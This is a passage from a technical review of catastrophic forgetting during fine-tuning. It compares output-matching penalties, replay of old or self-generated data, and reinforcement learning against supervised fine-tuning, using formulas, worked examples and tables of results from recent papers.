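$$p(i) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[i=y] + \lambda\,p_0(i)}{1+\lambda}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model's distribution. Suppose the starting model gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.7. With $\lambda=1$, the compromise gives them 0.6 and 0.35, so the right token wins. With $\lambda=4$ it gives them 0.36 and 0.56, and the model still prefers the wrong answer even if training goes perfectly. A penalty with $\lambda$ below 1 always leaves the right token with more than half the probability, so it limits the model's confidence more than its accuracy. But confidence matters when a model samples long answers, because a small chance of an old token at every step adds up.

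In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of penalty in models that give text answers to questions about images. They trained the models on five skills in sequence, including counting, reading clocks and naming birds, and measured general ability on eight other benchmarks. Training the whole language part of the model without a penalty raised scores on the new skills by 31.8 points on average but lowered the general scores by 23.3.

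The researchers trace much of this loss to a shift in the model's output probabilities. After learning to count, for example, a model gave number words more probability even when describing a picture. They report that a fully fine-tuned model can learn with minimal forgetting if a penalty keeps its outputs close to the original model's. But training only selected weights balanced learning and forgetting equally well or better without the penalty. Updating just the self-attention projections gained 24.9 points and lost 0.6, while updating two of the three matrices in each feed-forward block gained 30.5 and lost 2.1.

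Their penalty compares the model with its state just before the current task, not with the original model, so small changes could accumulate over many tasks without incurring a large penalty.

For CLIP, developers can avoid some of the conflict by choosing which outputs to match. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe two such methods. CAR-FT preserves how the model classifies an image's context instead of its subject. Lipsum-FT preserves how strongly each image matches $M$ random pieces of text:

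$$R = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\langle t_i, \phi_\theta(x)\rangle - \langle t_i, \phi_{\theta_0}(x)\rangle\right)^2$$

where $t_i$ is the vector for a piece of text and $\phi(x)$ is the image's final feature vector. Since these outputs are inner products, the penalty is really a weighted distance between the old and new feature vectors. With enough varied pieces of text, it can reach zero only if the final features have not changed at all, so the line between matching outputs and matching features is not sharp in CLIP.

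Studies also disagree about which of the two works better. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trained CLIP to withstand adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool it. Matching the original model's features markedly improved accuracy on ordinary images across 14 datasets. An earlier study of a similar method, PMG-AFT, found that matching outputs improved both robustness and ordinary accuracy, while matching features improved neither. The newer paper notes that its adversarial images distort CLIP's features, which may be why matching features helped. Its final method matches both features and outputs.

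### Inputs that the penalty does not cover

Matching the original model perfectly on the new inputs does not guarantee a match on other inputs. In the two-weight model, an output penalty on the new input, $(1,0)$, is $\lambda(w_1-1)^2$. Training never moves $w_2$, so this penalty has the same effect as L2-SP. The model gets both the new and the old answer wrong, and a stronger penalty would reduce the error on the old input only by making the model learn less of the new answer.

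If the developer instead applies the penalty to the old input, $(1,1)$, the penalty becomes $\lambda(w_1+w_2-2)^2$. This is zero at $(3,-1)$, where the model gets both answers right, and ordinary gradient descent will find it. L2-SP and elastic weight consolidation both penalise that solution. Output matching can therefore allow large weight changes that cancel out, but only if it uses inputs that exercise the old ability.

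A real model could have the same problem with the counting task. If the starting model already answers "how many?" with a number almost every time, a general bias towards numbers will hardly change its outputs on the training questions, although it could ruin its picture descriptions. Zhu and colleagues saw little forgetting with the penalty, so the bias probably did affect the outputs on their training examples to some extent. The penalty might prevent less forgetting with a different set of new tasks.

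Yuan and colleagues try to cover more inputs by applying random alterations to the new-task images. Their method penalises the squared difference between the old and new models' outputs on the altered images:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert f_\theta(\tilde x_i) - f_{\theta_0}(\tilde x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the altered version of image $x_i$. A second penalty encourages the model to give the same prediction before and after the alteration. They fine-tuned four versions of CLIP on ImageNet. In all four, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet itself and beat the starting model on collections of shifted images, such as sketches and artistic renditions. The existing penalties on weights, features and outputs did not manage this consistently across the four versions. Matching the old outputs on altered images helped more than the second penalty did alone,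 and the two together worked best.

Altered photographs can reasonably stand in for sketches and paintings of the same objects, but not for everything a model has learned. Distorting handwritten digits only produces more digits, so this approach would probably not have saved much of the ImageNet accuracy that AlexNet lost.

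## Can replayed or self-generated data prevent forgetting?

Replaying old data often prevents most forgetting, even when it makes up only a small share of the training examples. Developers who don't have the old data can often use text generated by the starting model instead. But long training runs on new data need much more replay than short ones, and replayed text protects only the abilities it exercises.

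### Mixing in a little old data

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, draw each training example from the old data with probability $p$ and from the new data otherwise. On average, the model therefore minimises

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{new}} + p\,L_{\text{old}}$$

so replay works like a regulariser whose penalty is the loss on old data.

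In the two-weight model, a penalty on the old input led training to $(3,-1)$, where both answers are right. Replay leads to the same weights for any replayed share $p$ between 0 and 1, so even a small share can be enough. A smaller share only makes $w_2$ take longer to reach $-1$. The share affects the final answers only if training stops early or no weights can fit both the old and new data.

To find out how much old data language models need, Bethune and colleagues pre-trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text. They then fine-tuned them on 12 other kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and code, with up to 30 million tokens of new data and replay shares of up to 5%. They evaluated each model at the point where its loss on held-out new text was lowest. Across 1,500 runs, the following formula predicted the loss on old text with an average error of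 about 0.5%:

$$L_{\text{old}} = L_{\text{old}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}^{0}$ is the loss on old text before fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of distinct tokens in the new data. The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each kind of new text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size, and replay reduces it as much as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$ would.

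For scientific papers from arXiv, the constants are $A=1523$, $B=544$, $E=0.06$, $\alpha=0.74$ and $\beta=0.30$. If the smallest model trains on 30 million tokens of papers without replay, the predicted rise in its loss on old text is

$$1523 \times \frac{(3\times10^{7})^{0.30}}{(4.1\times10^{7})^{0.74}} + 0.06 \approx 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68 \text{ nats}$$

With a 1% share of old data, $1+Bp$ is 6.44, which divides the first term by about 4. This lowers the predicted rise to $0.16+0.06=0.22$ nats. For the largest model, the same formula gives 0.11 nats without replay and 0.07 with it.

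With 1% replay, the smallest model still forgets about a third as much as it would without replay, so Bethune and colleagues' conclusion that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting is too strong for that model. Replay cannot remove the last 0.06 nats of forgetting. Even a model trained only on pre-training data would forget about that much, because fine-tuning uses a higher learning rate than the end of pre-training did.

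In one run, a 1% share was only about 600,000 tokens of old text. But the old text needs to be varied. When the researchers repeated a small sample many times, the model overfitted to it and did worse on other old text.

### Why long training needs more replay

A 1% replay share is probably too small for a large model that trains on billions of new tokens. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on legal or German text, using about 12 billion tokens in most runs. After NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on legal text with 10% replay, its loss on old text was still 0.125 nats higher than at the start, and its test scores had fallen by 6.7 points. The formula from Bethune and colleagues also predicts more forgetting with more new data, although these runs are far outside the range they tested.

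The table shows results for German with a larger share. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages, and gains in one group do not offset losses in another.

| Model | Replay share | Loss on German text | Rise in loss on old text | Fall in test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
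| Nemotron 30B | 0 | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 points |
| Nemotron 30B | 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0 | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 points |

Replay almost eliminated the rise in loss for the Qwen models, but their test scores still fell by about 4 points. Qwen's pre-training data are private, so the researchers replayed Nemotron's data instead and measured the loss on held-out text from the same collection. A model can keep predicting text from that collection well and still lose abilities it learned from other text.

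Replaying a fixed share of old data also spends training time on text that the model still predicts well. Replay on Demand chooses examples by how much the model could gain from them. It scores an old example by how much its loss has risen since fine-tuning began, and a new example by its current loss minus that of a specialist model already trained on the new data. An old web page whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.5 scores 0.5. A new legal passage scores 0.3 if its loss is 2.6 and the specialist's is 2.3, so the web page has priority.

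Replay therefore starts near zero and increases as the model forgets, reaching 19% to 32% of each batch by the end. On legal text, the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model learned as much as with 10% replay, but its loss on old data rose by 0.071 nats instead of 0.125, and its test scores fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The method did less well with substitute data. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 6.1 points after training on German, compared with 3.9 when replay was fixed at 32% of each batch. Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

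### Generating the old data

A language model can generate text that resembles its training data. Marek and colleagues therefore freeze a copy of the starting model, sample text from it, and add a loss on that text:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

The experiments tested two versions of $L_{\text{replay}}$. One is the ordinary next-token loss, which treats each token in the replayed text as the right answer. The other is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in the text.

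On text that the starting model generated, both versions have the same goal. If $p_0(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to a whole text $x$, and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability from the model in training, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\left[\ln p_0(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\left[-\ln p_\theta(x)\right]$$

Training cannot change the first term because the starting model is frozen. The second term is the average next-token loss on text generated by the starting model, so reducing that loss reduces the divergence.

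The next-token loss is noisier, however. Suppose the starting model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and fine-tuning has not changed them yet. The gradient for each word's score is its current probability, minus 1 if it is the sampled word:

| Sampled word | Chance of sampling it | Gradient for Canberra | Gradient for Sydney | Gradient for Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
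| Canberra | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model being fine-tuned still matches the starting model, training on a word sampled from the starting model moves its probabilities away from values that were already right. These changes cancel only over many samples. With a KL loss, the gradient for each word's logit is the current probability minus the starting one, which is zero while the models match, whichever word was sampled. Once the models differ, some noise remains even with KL, because a batch contains only some of the texts the starting model could have generated.

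On text from another source, the two losses no longer have the same target. The next-token loss pulls the model towards the word frequencies in that text, while the KL loss still pulls it towards the starting model's probabilities.

### From arithmetic to Verilog

Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in a row: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When they used a frozen copy of the model to generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new task, the model forgot nothing.

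They also used replay in the maths experiment in which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The KL loss led to the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real pre-training data or self-generated, and the next-token loss was only slightly worse. In both experiments, the model had enough spare capacity to learn the new material without overwriting the old.

Instruction-tuned models are harder to sample from, because their later training usually teaches them to write answers but not users' questions. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text, it produced text like its pre-training data, including the title of a medical trial, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science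 and general knowledge.

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its scores on those tests. The KL loss almost eliminated the forgetting, both with self-generated text and with the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. But training on the OLMo data with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss made the model learn a second new dataset on top of the Verilog. The KL loss only penalized changes in the model's predictions on the same text.

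Next-token loss on substitute data can reduce forgetting, and did so greatly in the Qwen models that trained on German. Those models were raw pre-trained models that lost so much without replay that even imperfect substitutes helped. An instruction-tuned model that trains on raw web text, however, may also lose some of its instruction tuning. Even general instruction data gave mixed results in the *CapTrack* experiments. The KL loss is therefore safer when the source of the replayed text is uncertain.

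### Is generated text better than real data?

In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) had already tried sampling text from a start token alone and training on it with the next-token loss. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, whose pre-training data are public, on maths problems. The last column is the average score on tests of commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and harder reasoning.

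| Added to the maths data | New maths score | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.6% | 29.5% |
| Nothing | 29.5% | 23.6% |
| Real pre-training text, equal amount | 15.1% | 24.7% |
| Starting model's answers to the maths problems | 19.7% | 25.1% |
| Self-generated text, equal amount | 26.0% | 27.4% |
| Self-generated text, half as much | 29.3% | 28.2% |

Training on the starting model's own answers to the maths problems worked badly because most of those answers were wrong, so the model was learning two conflicting answers to the same question. Output penalties on new inputs can cause the same problem.

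More surprisingly, self-generated text outperformed real pre-training text, which Bansal and Sanghavi suggest is too noisy. But nearly all of the difference in older abilities comes from one set of reasoning puzzles, on which the models scored 10.7% with real text and 23.2% with self-generated text. On commonsense reasoning, the two were almost equal. A simple L2 penalty on the weights also came close to the best result, with 28.4% on maths and 27.3% on older abilities. These results and those from Marek and colleagues suggest that self-generated text can replace real data, but they are weak evidence that it works better.

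An earlier method generates examples of particular tasks. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, use four steps:

1. Show the original base model two examples of an old task and have it write new ones.
2. Replace the answers with ones from the latest fine-tuned model, which knows the task better.
3. Group similar examples together and keep those nearest the centre of each group.
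4. Mix these examples into the training data for the next task.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on five language tasks in sequence, and its answers were scored by their overlap with reference answers. Averaged over three task orders, the final score was 19.0 without replay, 50.3 with replay of 10% of the real old data, and 52.2 with replay of generated examples. Training on all five tasks together gave a score of 53.1.

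Replaying generated examples protected general knowledge less well. When Huang and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B, an instruction-tuned model, on the same tasks, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 41.0% to 34.1% without replay and to 37.1% with generated examples. Replaying 10% of Alpaca's real instruction data gave a similar score of 36.4%. Those data teach a model to follow instructions and contain only a little of what it learned in pre-training.

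Developers can only generate examples of a task if they know which task they want to protect. In these experiments, examples without answers worked almost as well as examples with answers. Sampling from a start token doesn't require choosing tasks in advance, but developers can't control which abilities appear in the samples.

### When replay helps the new task

Replay can also improve performance on the new task, especially when new data are scarce. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pre-trained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. They shortened pre-training to make room for the replayed text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. To match the result with replay, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much new data in the best case, but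 only 1.09 times as much for code.

Replay helped most when the new kind of data had been rare in pre-training. When the researchers moved three quarters of the code data into pre-training, replay no longer helped with code. However, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found that replay in later training could not substitute for including the specialised data early.

Two larger experiments used substitutes for Llama 3's private training data. Adding general instruction data improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, and adding general web text improved its answers to questions in Basque by up to 2%. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay steadies the first few steps of fine-tuning and stops the model from overfitting to a small dataset.

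Bansal and Sanghavi found another possible reason when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average medical score from 41.6% to 48.1%, but halved how often it wrote "Wait", which usually marks the point where it begins to correct itself. When self-generated text was added to the training data, the model kept most of this habit and scored 52.5%. Replay may have helped here by preserving an existing skill that was also needed for the new task.

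### What replay costs

If a share $p$ of the training examples is old, the model needs $1/(1-p)$ times as many steps to train on the same amount of new data, which is 1.33 times as many for a 25% share and twice as many for 50%. Getting the full benefit of the new data can take even longer. Thede and colleagues found that training with fixed replay shares until learning levelled off took up to 2.27 times as long as training without replay.

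If the number of training steps is fixed, a large share of replayed or self-generated data leaves less training on the new task. Bansal and Sanghavi's OLMo model scored 22.5% on maths when trained on twice as much self-generated text as maths data, and it kept no more of its older abilities than with half as much. With a tenth as much, it scored 28.4% on maths and 27.6% on older abilities.

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is better to use extra computation for replay or for a larger model. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in turn. A 25% replay share was a better use of computation than a larger model, but raising the share to 50% was not. They also moved the weights most of the way back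 to an earlier position every 500 batches, which reduced forgetting further with almost no overhead.

Self-generated text is slow to produce because a model generates it one token at a time. The KL loss also requires the starting model's probabilities for every replayed token. Marek and colleagues limited the extra computation by making each replay batch a quarter the size of the new-task batch. Replay can also save time by letting a model train at a high learning rate without the severe forgetting this usually causes. In their experiments with English and Spanish, this greatly reduced the number of steps needed to learn Spanish.

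Sampling can also miss rare abilities. If only one text in 10,000 exercises an ability, a set of 5,000 samples has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. This can get worse when a method samples from the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, because old behaviour that has become rare appears in fewer and fewer samples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proposes adding a small share $\lambda$ of stored old examples to such training. The chance that a batch of $N$ examples contains none of the old behaviour is then at most $(1-\lambda)^N$, or about 4% for a 5% share and a batch of 64.

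Chat behaviour may be one of these gaps. The samples from Llama's start token resembled web pages and code. The tests after Verilog training covered only knowledge and reasoning, and did not measure whether the model still followed instructions or refused dangerous requests as before. To protect such behaviour, a developer would probably need to replay conversations as well.

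## Why does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) mostly strengthens answers that the starting model already sometimes gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually teaches answers from an outside source. In most direct comparisons, RL changes the model's outputs less than SFT does for the same gain on the new task, and the model forgets less. Researchers disagree about how well the size of that change predicts forgetting, and a higher learning rate for SFT may explain part of the gap in some studies.

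### Comparing RL and SFT at equal scores

In *RL's Razor*, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. Stronger models wrote the example answers for SFT on maths and chemistry, and the researchers kept only those with the right final result. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researchers measured forgetting with six general tests for the language models, and by testing whether the robot could still open and close drawers.

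The researchers trained dozens of models at different settings and plotted accuracy on the new task against scores on older tests for each method. As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' older test scores barely changed, while the SFT models' scores fell. The gap was widest in maths, where even small gains with SFT came with sharp losses. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their older abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task. The language-model runs did not include learning rates below 0.00001 for either method, so SFT at a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

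Robot models show the same pattern over longer sequences of tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that these models forgot little when they learned one task after another with RL, but forgot a lot when trained with SFT instead.

### A law that needs only new-task data

*RL's Razor* proposes that one quantity predicts forgetting whatever the training method:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx f\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{new}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]\right)$$

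Here $f$ is the same curve for RL and SFT. The law would be useful because a developer could calculate the divergence during training without any old data.

The researchers tested it most thoroughly on a small network. They first trained it on a few hundred images each of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The digit task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so for a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. RL rewarded any correct label, while SFT trained the network on an arbitrary choice of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit.

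Forgetting followed the same curve for RL and for two SFT labellings, across about 500 saved models per method. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(start‖tuned) on new-task inputs | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖start) on new-task inputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
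| Squared-distance measure of outputs (L2) | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 distance with Fisher weighting | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |

Both orders of the KL divergence predicted forgetting far better than any measure of weights or activations did. The two orders performed similarly, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one. In the language models, the order used in the law explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and the paper attributes part of the unexplained variation to noisy estimates of accuracy and divergence.

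One earlier explanation was that RL changes only a small share of the weights. *RL's Razor* traces this sparsity to bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that rounding erases small updates. A weight of 1 stays at 1 when an update adds 0.001. With a more precise format, the models performed identically but their updates were no longer sparse.

A correlation can't show that smaller output changes cause less forgetting, so the researchers also changed the SFT labels. For each digit image, they calculated the label probabilities that would always give the right parity while staying as close as possible to the starting model's, then trained on labels drawn from those probabilities. This "oracle" SFT forgot even less than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In this network, then, RL reduced forgetting only through the answers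 it led the model to adopt.

### Why a model's own answers change it less

Suppose a model gives four possible answers to a question with probabilities $(0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2)$, and only the first two are correct. One way to make the model always right is to sample its answers, throw away the wrong ones and train on the rest. The correct answers keep their 4:1 ratio, so the model ends at $(0.8, 0.2, 0, 0)$. Its divergence from the start is

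$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{start}) = 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

If a teacher happened to write the second answer, SFT would push the model towards $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, where the divergence is $\ln\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.30$ nats. Both models always answer correctly, but the SFT model assigns zero probability to the starting model's most probable answer.

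*RL's Razor* proves that throwing away the wrong answers gives the closest distribution to the start, in this order of KL, among all those that are always correct. It then treats RL as a repeated two-step process, in which $q_t$ is the reweighted distribution and $\pi_t$ is the model:

1. Find the always-correct distribution closest to the current model, $q_t = \arg\min_q \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_t)$.
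2. Fit the model to it, $\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$.

The theorem states that this process converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL(tuned‖start). It assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a family of models with a convenient geometry (an exponential family) that gives every answer some probability. It also assumes that some model in the family is always correct, and that each fitting step is exact or the errors add up to a finite total. Two of these assumptions conflict if taken literally, because a model that gives wrong answers some probability can't always be right, so the result makes sense only as a limit. The paper also acknowledges that neural networks generally lack the required geometry.

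In practice, RL takes small steps instead of fitting the reweighted distribution fully. If the model in the example had a separate score for each answer, the average first update would raise the first answer's score four times as much as the second's, so the model would end with a probability of more than 0.8 on the first answer. But even if it gave only that answer, the divergence would be $\ln\frac{1}{0.4} \approx 0.92$ nats, far below 2.30.

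The theorem concerns minimising KL(tuned‖start), whereas the law uses KL(start‖tuned). In the law's order, both final models in the example are infinitely far from the start, because they give zero probability to answers that the starting model used. We can compare them by leaving each model a total probability of 1% on the answers it dropped, split in their original proportions. The reweighted model is then 1.61 nats from the start and the one that learned the teacher's answer is 3.82, so both orders rank the models the same way. The two orders need not agree in general, and the theorem does not prove the law.

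*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the example answers used in SFT contain many tokens to which the model gives a low probability while strongly favoring another token, which may explain why SFT changes the model more. Such tokens are rare in text the model writes itself, since a token with a probability of 1% is sampled only about once in 100 tries. Ignoring them during SFT greatly reduced the loss of general abilities.

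### Negative examples, skipped questions or on-policy data?

RL differs from SFT in several ways, and researchers have credited different ones for the reduced forgetting. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision-language model on seven sets of visual questions, one after another. After the last set, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from its best level with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO, a common RL method. On MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test, the model's score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and rose to 48.3% with GRPO.

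These results probably overstate the advantage of RL. The learning rate for SFT was ten times higher, although the batch sizes also differed. SFT also learned much more on questions about pathology images (62.2% against 41.3%). Another RL method, ReMax, cut the MMLU-Pro score to 35.4%, so RL doesn't always prevent forgetting.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer $i$ the weight

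$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The negative weights push wrong answers down. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every difference from the average is zero and the reward produces no update.

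*RL's Razor* says that Lai and colleagues attribute RL's lower forgetting to negative examples. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they instead attribute it to RL skipping updates on questions far beyond the model's ability, where SFT keeps pushing the model towards an example answer. They acknowledge that they have not proved this explanation.

To separate negative examples from on-policy data, *RL's Razor* compares four training methods on the chemistry questions:

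| Source of answers | Learns from right answers only | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce retained about as much prior knowledge as GRPO, while SimPO, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers, resembled SFT. This is good evidence against negative examples being the main reason RL forgets less. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that RL forgets less because it skips some updates, since 1–0 Reinforce also learns nothing from questions that the model always gets wrong.

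Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) test that idea better in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two safety tests. Their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model include REINFORCE, a simple RL method that does not compare answers within a group. Each cell shows the gain in points on the new task, then the drop elsewhere. A negative drop means a slight improvement.

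| New task | SFT on a larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Comparing answers within each group helped GRPO learn more, but REINFORCE, which doesn't do this, also forgot little on two of the three tasks. Chen and colleagues then tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training. This dataset left out every question the model failed in all five attempts, but training on it still caused a lot of forgetting, so leaving out questions the model can't answer isn't enough to prevent it.

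RL from human feedback often penalizes divergence from the starting model, but this penalty doesn't explain the gap either. Chen and colleagues got similar results without it, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. When Lai and colleagues removed it, average accuracy hardly changed, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times.

Some of the damage from SFT was probably to the model's default behaviour rather than its abilities. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzle, the Llama model's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. It had probably begun treating every prompt as a puzzle, as in the earlier account by Kotha and colleagues, since two passes through number puzzles are unlikely to have erased its ability to converse.

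### One peak or many

The usual description of SFT and RL suggests the opposite result. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises a model for missing anything the target distribution contains. RL with a penalty of strength $\beta$ minimises KL(model‖target), where

$$p_{\text{target}}(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This penalises a model for outputs that the target rarely produces, but lets it leave out parts of the target. In the four-answer example with $\beta = 0.2$, the target is about $(0.795, 0.199, 0.004, 0.003)$. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one might expect RL to concentrate on the new task and drop old behaviour.

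Chen and colleagues found that whether RL forgets less than SFT depends on the shape of the model's starting distribution. They used bell curves on a number line, where a peak near −3 represented old knowledge and a peak at 3.5 represented the new task. A model with a single peak had to stretch or move it to learn the new task. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 with the SFT objective and 0.70 with the RL objective, so SFT forgot slightly less.

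A model with a second peak at 0.5 gave the opposite result. The RL objective moved the second peak to the new task and left the old peak nearly unchanged, while the SFT objective reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like this two-peak model because they already have many kinds of behaviour. But SFT used a learning rate 15 times higher than RL in that comparison, and at the lower rate it failed to learn the new peak. RL also caused forgetting when the second peak started further from the new task.

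*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses the two-peak case mathematically. Let $w$ be the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour and $a$ the share it should keep. If the old and new outputs do not overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, the two objectives reduce to

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \ln\frac{1}{1-w}, \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = w\ln\frac{w}{a} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{1-a}$$

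The SFT loss falls from 1.39 at $w=0.75$ to 0.11 at $w=0.1$ and zero at $w=0$, so training removes the old behaviour entirely. The RL loss is zero at $w=a$. When the peaks overlap, RL can also shift the old peak, but the bound on this shift contains the factor $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. This factor falls from 0.61 at a distance of 2 to 0.01 at a distance of 6.

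The comparison gives RL a large advantage, however, because the RL target includes the old behaviour and the SFT data do not. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the result depends on the targets as well as the objectives. SFT would also settle at $w=a$ if a share $a$ of its data were old, and RL would also end at $w=0$ if its target contained only new behaviour. The analysis shows how including old behaviour in the target protects that behaviour, but it can't explain why RL without a penalty forgot so little in the language-model experiments. It also leaves out prompts, which let a real model learn new answers to chemistry questions without writing fewer poems when asked for them.

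### Where the law breaks down

The law can't hold for every training method. In the two-weight model, ordinary fine-tuning and replay end with the same answer to the new input, but only replay keeps the old answer right, so a method can reduce forgetting without reducing the change on new-task inputs. The law is more plausible as a comparison between methods that train only on the new task. *RL's Razor* acknowledges that nobody yet knows why changes on new-task inputs should predict damage on other inputs.

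Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL(start‖tuned) and forgetting in two small models. These are some of their results:

| Model and new task | Training | KL from start | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | SFT on its own earlier answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
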